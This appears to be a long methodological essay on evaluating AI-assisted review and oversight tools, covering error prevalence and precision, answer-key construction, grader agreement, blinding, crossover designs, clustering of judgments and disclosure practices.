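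| Kind of planted error | Number | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system | Sampled errors that both people thought worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and main claims) | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
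| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The full system did better on every kind of error. It did worst on presentation and significance, but the two people also rejected most of the sampled errors in those categories. Missing a trivial flaw is not really a failure, so 63.9% may understate how many important errors the system catches. The sample is too small to say by how much. Checks of other planted sets found a higher share of valid errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) judged 33 of 40 sampled errors valid, and in *FLAWS* (2025) the figures were 53 of 59 for errors planted by one model and 57 of 59 for another.

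Like Litvak's benchmark, the AAAI test measured only recall, so it did not penalize false alarms. In the conference's survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also as more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues.

### Why the set needs error-free items

To measure false alarms, researchers have to include items with nothing wrong in them. In Mahmud's benchmark, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, but GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8%. A test with only faulty designs would have made GPT-4.1 look like the better reviewer.

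Including sound items is not enough, because their share of the set changes how trustworthy the tool's flags appear. Take an invented tool that flags 80% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones, and give it 1,000 items:

| Share of items that are faulty | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 of 500, or 80% |
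| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 40 of 230, or 17% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 8 of 206, or 4% |

The tool is equally good in every row. When half the items are faulty, four in five of its flags are right, but when 5% are faulty, only about one in six is. For any other share, the calculation is:

precision = (faulty share × recall) ÷ (faulty share × recall + sound share × share of sound items flagged)

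A faulty share of 5% is not unusually low. In the audit of court judgments described earlier, it was 4%. A company that tests its tool on a set in which half the items are faulty, and publishes only the precision, gives customers a figure they will probably never see in practice. If it also publishes recall and the share of sound items flagged, customers can calculate the precision for their own share of faulty items.

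"False-positive rate" usually means the share of sound items that a tool flags, but Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of flags on unaltered papers that are clearly false. By their definition, the rate can rise even when a tool makes fewer false flags. With more detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made 9 false flags on the machine learning papers instead of 12. But its total number of flags fell from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%.

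The formula also assumes that people and the tool behave the same way whatever the share of faulty items, but people tend to miss more faulty items when those are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted ones. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

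The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, which could account for some of the difference. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task that produced a similar pattern. As the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 10% and then 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 16% and then 30%. Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average, and taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate further.

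A study with many faulty items may therefore make unassisted reviewers look better than they are in their ordinary work, which leaves the tool less room to help. It could also exaggerate the tool's benefit, since reviewers who see mostly correct flags have more reason to trust them. A company can't tell which effect is larger without testing at a realistic share of faulty items. If that share is 1%, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 items to find 50 errors. The mammogram study suggests a way to reduce the extra work. A company could add planted errors to its ordinary review queue at a low rate, as long as something stops them from being released.

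### What to disclose

A company should say where its items came from and how it sampled them, which ones it excluded and why, what share were faulty, and how they overlap with the tool's training data. It should also publish some items as examples and either release the full set or seal part of it for outsiders to use. Most of this fits in a paragraph. For an invented code reviewer, it might read:

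> We drew 600 pull requests at random from the 21,400 that our engineers merged between January and June. Before running the tool, we excluded 48 that changed only documentation and 31 that no longer compiled. Of the remaining 521, 33 contained known natural errors, and we planted errors in 40 others, which raised the share with errors from 6% to 14%. The tool's training data contains none of these pull requests but does include earlier versions of the same codebase. We have published 20 randomly chosen items and will publish 200 more after the test, and an outside body holds the rest.

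It matters how many tasks each filter removes, because a filter that sounds harmless can still remove much of the set. Biswas and colleagues kept only papers whose source files they could find online and compile. They report that game theory and economics made up about a third of the final 120 papers and computer vision a tenth. But they don't say how many papers each filter removed, so readers can't tell how much the filters affected that mix.

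A company's statement that it did not train on the test set covers only one kind of overlap with the training data. The tool may still have trained on other files from the same project, or on bugs that the same contractors planted in the same style. The company should select the example items at random, because if it chooses them by hand, it will be tempted to pick ones that make its tool look good.

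### The risk that published items leak

Companies can object that publishing a task set ruins it. Once the items are online, they may enter the training data of later models, which can then recall the answers instead of finding the errors. This has happened with a popular public coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives two reasons for abandoning it: many of the problems the company audited had faulty test cases, and models had trained on the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and that OpenAI is now building non-public tests.

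Teo and colleagues warn that a tool could also identify planted errors by finding the original paper online and comparing it with the altered version. This was possible in the AAAI test, because the original papers were online and one stage of the review system could search the web. Biswas and colleagues don't report that the system looked up the originals, but a company running a similar test could prevent this by turning off web access.

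The objection is a good reason to keep items private before a test, but a weaker reason to keep them private forever. If a company tests its tool in March and publishes the items in April, a model trained in May may have seen them, but the March result is unaffected and outsiders can now examine the items behind it. Keeping items private also doesn't stop them from overlapping with the company's own training data, which is where OpenAI got most of its items for the CriticGPT study.

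The company can make a new set of tasks for later tests. Litvak accepts that publishing the 100 errors makes them useless as a benchmark, but argues that anyone could repeat the exercise with ten new papers. Biswas and colleagues designed their process so that others can run it on papers from another conference. Natural errors are harder to replace because someone has to find them first.

A new set of items may, however, be easier or harder than the old one. If a tool scored 71% last year and its successor scores 80% on this year's items, the successor may be no better. To compare them, the company would have to run both versions on the new set, which means keeping the old version working.

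## What counts as an error, and who decides

Every recall figure depends on a list of errors, and someone has to decide what goes on it. A code reviewer might object to a crash, a misleading comment, a slow loop or a variable name. A company that counts all four as errors will publish a different figure from one that counts only the crash, even if both test the same tool on the same code.

Take an invented task set with 100 minor faults and 50 serious ones:

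| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults found | 40 of 100, or 40% | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Serious faults found | 30 of 50, or 60% | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| All faults found | 70 of 150, or 47% | 100 of 150, or 67% |

The company could truthfully announce that recall rose from 47% to 67%, even though reviewers miss as many serious faults as before. If a serious fault does 20 times as much harm as a minor one, the tool raises the share of harm that reviewers prevent from 58% to only 61%.

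### An experiment with 29 developers

A real experiment produced a similar pattern. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, review small programs with and without an automated review. The tool was ChatGPT Plus running GPT-4, which is now an old model, so the results are weak evidence of how many bugs a current tool would find, but better evidence of how people behave when they start from someone else's list.

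The researchers took six programs, each written in both Java and Python, and planted 48 issues in them. They modeled the mix on an earlier study of real code reviews, in which 77% of the issues reviewers raised were about how easy the code was to maintain and 23% were about whether it worked. If "error" meant only code that doesn't work, it would leave out most of what code reviewers report.

Each developer was meant to review three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they worked alone. In another, ChatGPT's review was already in their editor as comments they could keep, change or delete. In the third, the comments listed every planted issue. The researchers had written that list themselves but told the developers it was automated, to see what people would do with a perfect tool. Some developers didn't finish, so the researchers analyzed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen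 so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

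With ChatGPT's review, developers reported 53% more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (no need to fix before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unassisted developers found averaged 1.8, and the extra issues that ChatGPT found averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues concluded that the tool led people to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. Both raters gave a 1 to a comment in which ChatGPT called a method's logic sound and suggested adding explanatory comments. ChatGPT missed a bug that made a program use base 8 when converting numbers to hexadecimal, which is base 16.

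The automated review also drew developers' attention to the places it had marked. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average and added about 4.7 of their own per review, while developers working alone found 7.7. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added few more. Each assisted review covered about as many lines as an unassisted one, but different assisted reviewers tended to comment on the same lines. A second assisted reviewer would therefore catch less of what the first one missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own.

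The tool also did not save time, even when all its comments were correct, probably because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Assisted reviews took longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors.

The experiment was small, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect real effects. Their regression model estimates that ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to about double. If a developer working alone would find an issue 50% of the time, a developer with the review might find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that counting issues can exaggerate a tool's benefit,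 but weak evidence that the benefit for serious issues was zero. It also did not measure false alarms, because the researchers took a developer's decision to keep a comment as a sign that the developer thought it valid. They published their materials and data, so outsiders who prefer another definition of an issue can recount.

### When a comment counts as finding an error

Suppose the answer key lists a crash on line 40 when a list is empty, and a reviewer writes, "Line 40 looks fragile." Under a lenient rule, the reviewer has found the error because the comment points to the right place. A strict rule would also require the reviewer to say what is wrong.

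The choice of matching rule can nearly double recall. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models working alone. The study compares two matching rules on the same reviews, but because the AI models worked alone, it doesn't measure whether AI helps human reviewers. One rule requires only that two criticisms have the same target, while the other requires that they make the same point. If one reviewer says that a figure lacks error bars and another says that its colors are hard to tell apart, they match under the first rule only. Together, the three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the human reviewers' criticisms under the first rule and 46.3% under the second.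 When one human reviewer was compared with another, the rates were 43.8% and 25.8%.

The researchers had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they had a model, GPT-5.4, do the matching. On 164 pairs that people had labeled, it recognized 87.1% of the matches and wrongly accepted 3.2% of the non-matches. But matches are rare, which lowers precision here just as it does when few items are faulty. By the researchers' estimate, only 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers matched. The model would report a match for about 6.05% of such pairs, and about half of those reports would be wrong. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

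true rate = (reported rate − share of non-matches accepted) ÷ (share of matches recognized − share of non-matches accepted)

For those pairs, the correction gives (6.05 − 3.2) ÷ (87.1 − 3.2), or 3.4%. A company that uses a model to match comments to its answer key should publish the model's error rates, because outsiders can't make the correction without them.

Reviewers also need a rule for what counts as one error. One comment can describe several issues, so Tufano and colleagues counted issues instead of comments. Two of the researchers counted separately and disagreed on only three of the 72 reviews. A tool can also report the same faulty function at each of the five places where a program calls it. If one fix would remove all five reports, counting them as five errors overstates what the tool found.

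Remarks about style can distort the result. A tool that makes many of them looks thorough if graders count them as errors found, and unreliable if graders count them as false alarms. Kim and colleagues put typos and matters of style in a separate category, "marginally significant", between points that would meaningfully improve the paper and points that the reviewer should have left out. To deal with vague comments, they counted a criticism as correct only if it was clearly stated.

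Reviewers should also be able to say that they cannot tell, but how a company scores that answer can decide whether its tool appears to help. In this invented example, reviewers look at 100 faulty items:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "There is an error" | 50 | 60 |
| "There is no error" | 30 | 38 |
| "Cannot tell" | 20 | 2 |
| Recall if "cannot tell" counts as a miss | 50% | 60% |
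| Recall if the company drops those answers | 63% | 61% |
| Recall if "cannot tell" counts as a catch | 70% | 62% |

The tool made people more decisive, and many of their new decisions were wrong. Whether that matters depends on how a workplace handles items its reviewers are unsure about. If those items go to a second reviewer who usually finds the error, "cannot tell" is close to a catch, and the tool does harm. If someone approves them anyway, "cannot tell" counts as a miss. Publishing separate counts of catches, misses and "cannot tell" answers lets readers apply the rule that fits their own workplace.

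### When experts disagree about the answer

Deciding whether a criticism deserves attention often takes judgment, unlike checking whether a program passes a test. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the scientists asked whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Who reviewed better depended on which of these criteria counted. On correctness alone, the best human reviewer of each paper averaged 92.3%, and GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 86.2%. But when a criticism had to meet all three criteria, GPT-5.2 led 60.0% to 48.2%.

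The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim and colleagues regard this as a stricter bar for the AI, but the limit could also have helped it, since a reviewer limited to five points can leave out the weak ones.

Severity was the hardest thing to agree on. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, and the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9% of the time. The two developers who rated severity for Tufano and colleagues did not agree closely either, although they chose opposite ends of the scale for only 5% of issues. This is a problem because readers most need results by severity. It helps to define each severity level by the response it requires, such as blocking the release, as the developers' scale did.

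Some of these disagreements arise because graders need knowledge that the rating form can't supply. GPT-5.2 generated a comment criticizing a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep such material internal. A grader from another field might have accepted the omission as a serious flaw.

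Raw agreement can also make an answer key look better than it is. Most of the criticisms were correct, and two people who each marked a random 89% of them as correct would agree about 80.4% of the time. The actual raters agreed 85.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the raters closed. Here it is (85.8 − 80.4) ÷ (100 − 80.4), or 0.28, which by convention counts as only "fair." Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most items fall into one category and comes out at 0.82. A company could choose to report either statistic, so it should publish the counts behind them.

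Some questions are harder still because nobody can look up or test the answer, such as which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark built from this question. Ten safety researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark includes two proposals as a pair only if one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the answer key.

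Baig and colleagues estimated how well people do on the resulting 92 pairs by using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the key. These scores matched the key 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5, the best AI model they tested.

The 77% figure depends on which pairs were counted. The researchers removed some pairs so that a few proposals wouldn't dominate, and removing different pairs could have produced a figure anywhere from 70% to 82%. The figure also excludes seven pairs on which the other researchers had no strict preference. On the rest, the majority of those researchers agreed with the key on 63 pairs and disagreed on 16, and they split evenly on six. Agreement is therefore 80% if the 13 undecided pairs are excluded and 68% if they count as failures. One person also supplied about 40% of the key, so a model could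 do well partly by matching that person's preferences.

Adjudication, in which raters discuss a disagreement and try to settle it, did not raise the researchers' overall agreement with colleagues outside their pair. Their preferences matched those colleagues' preferences 53% of the time before discussion, little better than a coin toss, and 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident after discussion.

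The recorded discussions suggest why. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. But in 23% of cases, people had different expectations about what would work, and in 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Two people can settle such a dispute without getting any closer to what a third expert would say. A company should therefore report agreement both before and after adjudication, and preferably also agreement with people who took no part in the discussion.

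Selecting confident judgments and large score gaps makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the difficult cases. A company that tested an oversight tool on such a key would learn how much the tool helps when experts find the answer clear, but reviewers may need help more when experts find it unclear.

### How a flawed key changes the measured gain

An answer key with random mistakes makes a tool's benefit look smaller. Suppose reviewers choose between two answers and their mistakes are unrelated to the key's. A reviewer then scores a point by being right where the key is right, or by being wrong where the key is wrong:

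measured accuracy = (reviewer's accuracy × key's accuracy) + (reviewer's error rate × key's error rate)

If the answer key is right 90% of the time and a tool raises reviewers' true accuracy from 60% to 80%, their measured accuracy rises from 58% to 74%, a gain of 16 points instead of 20. In general, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (2 × the key's accuracy − 1), so if the key were right half the time, the measured gain would be zero.

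The same reasoning gives a rough interpretation of 77% agreement. If every question has a right answer and two equally good experts err independently, they will agree 77% of the time when each is right about 87% of the time. A true gain of ten points in accuracy would then appear as a gain of about seven points in agreement with an expert. A perfect judge would agree with an expert about 87% of the time, so 77% is not the most that a tool could achieve. These assumptions are generous for research proposals, where some questions may have no right answer.

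The distortion is worse when the key contains the same mistakes as the tool. In another invented example, experts prepare a key for 100 items after seeing the tool's verdicts, and they accept ten wrong verdicts. Reviewers working alone judge 72 of the other 90 items correctly, along with eight of those ten. Their true accuracy is 80%, but under the key those eight answers count as wrong and their two mistaken answers count as right, so they score 74%. Assisted reviewers judge 80 of the 90 correctly and follow the tool on all ten of its mistakes. Their true accuracy is also 80%, but they score 90%. The study would report a gain of 16 points even though the tool did not improve accuracy.

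This is a realistic danger because showing people the tool's output is an easy way to build an answer key. OpenAI did this when it rechecked "flawless" training data: contractors judged CriticGPT's reports while looking at its critiques.

But a key made without the tool's help is likely to be incomplete. In the *Nature*-family study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had said. The scientists judged 81.8% of those correct, compared with 84.4% of the matched criticisms. Out of 100 AI criticisms, a key made from the human reviews would therefore have treated about 21 correct ones as false alarms. It would also have accepted about 12 incorrect ones, because a human reviewer had made the same point.

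It is probably best to make the answer key before the test and correct it afterward. Experts first write the key without seeing the tool's output. After the test, adjudicators check every reported error that is missing from the key, without knowing which reports came from assisted reviewers. The company then rescores the assisted and unassisted groups against the corrected key. Publishing the results under both keys would show how much the corrections changed them.

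### What to disclose

The most useful document to publish is the codebook, which contains the rules that graders follow. General definitions matter less than rulings on borderline cases, because those are where two honest graders would differ. An extract for an invented code reviewer might look like this:

| What the reviewer wrote | How graders score it |
|---|---|
| "Line 40 looks fragile," where the key lists a crash on line 40 | Not a find, because the comment doesn't name the fault |
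| The same missing check, reported at five places | One find if a single fix removes all five |
| "Rename this variable" | A style remark, which is neither a find nor a false alarm |
| A plausible fault that is not in the key | Two adjudicators check it and, if they confirm it, add it to the key for both groups |
| "This may fail on large files, but I can't be sure" | "Cannot tell," which has its own column in the results |

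Baig and colleagues published rules of this kind. They told researchers to mark proposals as roughly equal when unsure, and not to penalize a proposal for choosing the wrong model or dataset, which is easy to fix later. But they share the benchmark and ratings only with AI safety researchers who ask, so other readers can't see how the researchers applied the rules.

A company should publish its codebook, severity scale and matching rule. It should also say who made the answer key, whether they had seen the tool's output, how often they agreed before and after adjudication, and how many items they could not settle. The company can do this without releasing private code or users' data.

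Results by severity should include the number of errors at each level, because serious errors are usually few. In the example that opened this section, both groups found 30 of the 50 serious faults, but 50 faults are too few to show that the tool made no difference. If each fault counts as an independent trial, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 19 percentage points worse with the tool to about 19 points better. To show that its tool helps with serious errors, a company will need far more than 50 of them.

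## The reviewers and graders, and the rules they work under

Two companies can test the same tool on the same items with the same answer key and still get different results because they recruited different reviewers. Suppose a tool raises the share of errors that beginners find from 40% to 60%, and the share that experts find from 70% to 72%. A company that tests it on four beginners for every expert will measure an average gain of about 16 percentage points, while one that tests it on four experts for every beginner will measure about 6. A customer whose reviewers are all experts should expect a gain of 2 points, but can't work that out unless the company says who its reviewers were.

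### Facts about people that change the result

Years of experience are a weak measure of how well a reviewer knows the subject. A programmer who has used Python for a decade may know nothing about the payment rules a piece of code is supposed to follow, and may miss errors that a junior colleague on the payments team would catch. A tool with access to the rules would probably help the experienced programmer more than the junior colleague.

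Reviewers who have practiced on examples of the tool's mistakes will probably check its output more carefully than reviewers who have only watched a demonstration of its successes. Reviewers also get better at the task itself with practice, as those in the DeepMind study did.

A time limit can create a benefit or hide one. If an item takes 30 minutes to review alone and 10 minutes with the tool, a 10-minute limit will make the tool look indispensable. With a one-hour limit, reviewers may find the same errors with or without it.

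Pay can have a similar effect. A fixed fee per item rewards reviewers for accepting the tool's verdict and moving on. A bonus for each reported error encourages them to pad their reviews, which is easier when a tool supplies suggestions. Rules on other software also matter, because a reviewer with a public chatbot open isn't really working unassisted.

Reviewers who know that a company is testing its own product may guess which result it wants. Employees have more reason to care about that result, since their colleagues built the tool, and they may know the codebase and how the tool behaves better than any customer would. Employees are therefore the right participants for testing a claim about the company's internal reviews, but their results are weak evidence for a claim about reviews elsewhere.

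### Who reviews which items

The simplest arrangement is to give the tool to one group of people and not to another. What reviewers learn from the tool then can't affect the unassisted reviews. But the groups may differ in skill by chance, even if the company assigned people at random. With ten people in each group, two exceptional reviewers can move a group's average by several points.

If each reviewer works both with and without the tool, the company can compare that person's results under the two conditions. Differences in how well reviewers perform overall then no longer add to the uncertainty of the comparison, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017).

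When the same reviewers work both with and without the tool, the order of the sessions can distort the result. Suppose the tool raises scores by 10 points and practice adds another 5 by the second session. If everyone uses the tool second, the measured gain will be 15 points. If people are tired by then, it may be less than 10. The usual solution is to have half the reviewers start with the tool and half without it.

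That doesn't remove carry-over, the effect of the first session on the second. Reviewers who start with the tool may learn from it what to look for. Suppose people find 50% of errors alone and 60% with the tool, but those who used the tool first then find 56% alone. They appear to gain 4 points from the tool while the others gain 10, so the study reports an average gain of 7. Comparing only the first sessions would give the correct gain of 10 points, but from half the data.

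Drug trials often deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that this is often impossible in software engineering, because participants would have to unlearn a technique. They looked for threats to validity in 67 experiments in which each participant worked under every condition. The experimenters had properly addressed only 29.5% of those threats, and had included carry-over in their statistical models in about 3% of cases. All the papers cited guidelines on how to analyze such experiments, so the field as a whole probably does worse.

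Items also differ in difficulty. If assisted reviewers get one set and unassisted reviewers another, an easier set can look like a benefit of the tool. Each item should therefore appear in both conditions, but with different reviewers, because someone who sees an item twice may remember it. A layout that Judd and colleagues call counterbalanced meets all these requirements. With 20 reviewers and 50 items, it looks like this:

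| | Items 1–25 | Items 26–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers 1–10 | With the tool | Without the tool |
| Reviewers 11–20 | Without the tool | With the tool |

Half the reviewers in each row should start with the tool. Carry-over can still occur, so the company should also record the order in which each person saw the items.

### Blinding reviewers and graders

Reviewers can see whether a tool's comments are on their screen, and believing they have help may change how they work. Researchers in many drug trials guard against a similar effect by not telling patients whether they are taking the drug or an inert pill.

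In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen. For half of the task, they believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their performance and stress, although no AI was used. They tended to do better in that half, even if they had read that the AI would make them perform worse. Using a model of the participants' decisions, the researchers attributed the difference to faster gathering of information.

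Kosch, Welsch and colleagues found in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) that people who believed an AI was helping them with word puzzles also expected to do better. Those with higher expectations solved more puzzles, though this may be because people who are good at puzzles expected more of themselves. Both tasks are much simpler than reviewing code, so neither experiment shows how large the effect would be there.

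A company could give the unassisted group a fake tool, but the tool's comments would have to look plausible while being useless, and checking them would waste the reviewers' time. It is easier to compare two working versions of a tool without telling reviewers which is which, but this measures only the difference between the versions.

Graders, by contrast, don't need to know who had the tool. The company can remove the labels, put all the reviews in the same format and shuffle them. The wording of some reviews may still reveal that the tool was used, particularly if reviewers keep its comments unchanged, as CriticGPT's users often did. To prevent this, someone outside the study could rewrite each comment as a location, a fault and a consequence. Graders should also come from a different pool than the reviewers, unlike in the CriticGPT study.

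The company can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which reviews were assisted. If half the reviews were assisted and graders are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked. If they are right 80% of the time, they could tell the reviews apart, although this may be because the assisted ones were better.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies, covering 83 medical trials, that compared assessors who knew which patients got the treatment with blinded assessors in the same trial. The unblinded assessors probably exaggerated the benefits. On average, if blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of a bad outcome, unblinded assessors would have found that it cut them by 57%.

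The effect of blinding seems to depend on how much judgment the assessment requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect when researchers pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but a large one in studies of subjective outcomes alone. For oversight tools, blinding therefore probably matters most when graders decide whether a vague comment describes the error in the answer key, and it matters little when a test suite determines whether a program works.

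### What published studies leave out

Researchers often don't report these details. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, studied papers from major computational linguistics conferences in which people judged long passages of AI-written text. They read 284 papers by hand, used a model to label about 1,800 more, and checked for 20 details that other researchers would need. Among the papers they read by hand, the shares reporting some of these details were:

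| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people were asked to judge | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of people judging | 77% |
| Guidelines given to them | 52% |
| Agreement between them | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Image or code of the screen they used | 28% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
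| Filtering of the judgments, such as attention checks | 6% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed to detect an effect | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, although Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16. They gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief. Some of the low figures exaggerate the problem, since a paper whose researchers discarded no judgments had no filtering to report.

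The percentages are also approximate. In a check on five papers, the contributors who did much of the reading agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions. Elsewhere, the paper gives 73% for what appears to be the same check. Readers would need the underlying judgments to tell which figure is right.

These were academic papers that had passed peer review. Company announcements usually don't go through peer review, so they may well leave out more.

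### Why 1,000 judgments can be worth 170

A company may report the number of judgments in its study as if each were a separate piece of evidence. Suppose 20 reviewers judge 50 items each, for a total of 1,000 judgments. Some reviewers tend to be more careful than others across all 50 items, so judgments by the same person resemble each other. The within-reviewer correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if knowing who made a judgment does not help predict whether it is right, and 1 if each reviewer is either always right or always wrong.

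Education researchers have the same problem with students taught in groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard formula for the design effect, which is how many times larger a sample has to be because of the resemblance. Adapted to reviewers, it is:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (judgments per reviewer − 1)

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49, or 5.9. The 1,000 judgments therefore carry as much information as 1,000 ÷ 5.9, or about 170, independent ones. If the reviewers were right 70% of the time, the 95% interval would extend about 7 points on each side, compared with 3 points for 1,000 independent judgments. A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme, since most correlations of this kind lie between 0 and 0.20.

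Recruiting more reviewers helps much more than giving the same people more items:

| Reviewers | Items each | Judgments | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 50.9 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 526 |

At this correlation, 20 reviewers can never provide more than the equivalent of 200 independent judgments. The loss is usually smaller when the same people work with and without the tool, because differences in their general skill cancel out. But the formula doesn't account for differences between items. If all 20 people review the same 50 items, and the tool happens to be unusually good at several of them, the study will overstate the tool's benefit however many people take part.

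The analysis therefore has to allow for variation among both people and items. For the counterbalanced layout, a formula from Judd and colleagues can be rearranged to give the squared standard error of the tool's measured benefit:

(variance of the benefit among reviewers ÷ number of reviewers) + (variance of the benefit among items ÷ number of items) + (4 × remaining variance ÷ number of judgments)

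Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the remaining variance covers everything the first two terms leave out. Suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points among reviewers and 20 points among items, and the remaining variance is 2,000. With 20 reviewers and 50 items, the calculation is 100 ÷ 20 + 400 ÷ 50 + 8,000 ÷ 1,000, or 5 + 8 + 8 = 21. The standard error is the square root of 21, about 4.6 points, so the 95% interval extends about 9 points on each side of the estimate. Using only the last term would give about 5.5 points on each side, and a gain of 7 points would wrongly appear statistically significant.

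Ten times as many reviewers would still leave an interval of about 6 points on each side, mainly because there are only 50 items. Having too few items is a common weakness in psychology, where researchers often assume that enough participants will make up for it. In one research area that Judd and colleagues mention, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

Researchers use a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates these variances along with the average benefit. Averaging ratings before comparing them can account for some of the variation. Kim and colleagues averaged the ratings for each *Nature*-family paper before comparing human and AI reviewers, so a paper with many criticisms counted no more than a paper with few. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) compared an AI with human audiologists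 on 58 simulated cases, with two blinded graders rating each consultation. The researchers averaged the two ratings and analyzed the 58 differences between the AI and the human audiologists, not 232 separate ratings. This allowed for variation among cases, but only four graders took part, so the result is weaker evidence of what other graders would have thought.

Ignoring who made the judgments can make a study look large enough when it isn't. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models using ratings of social media comments. The same people had rated the comments in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. The fivefold increase is approximate because the paper tested only a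 few sample sizes, and on some other measures the number only doubled.

### What to disclose

A company should publish:

- how it recruited reviewers and graders, how many people started, and whom it excluded and why
- the instructions and screens for each condition, word for word
- how much training people had on the task and with the tool
- the time limits, and how long people actually took
- the rate of pay, what it depended on, and any bonuses
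- which other tools people could use
- how it assigned people and items to conditions, and in what order people saw the items
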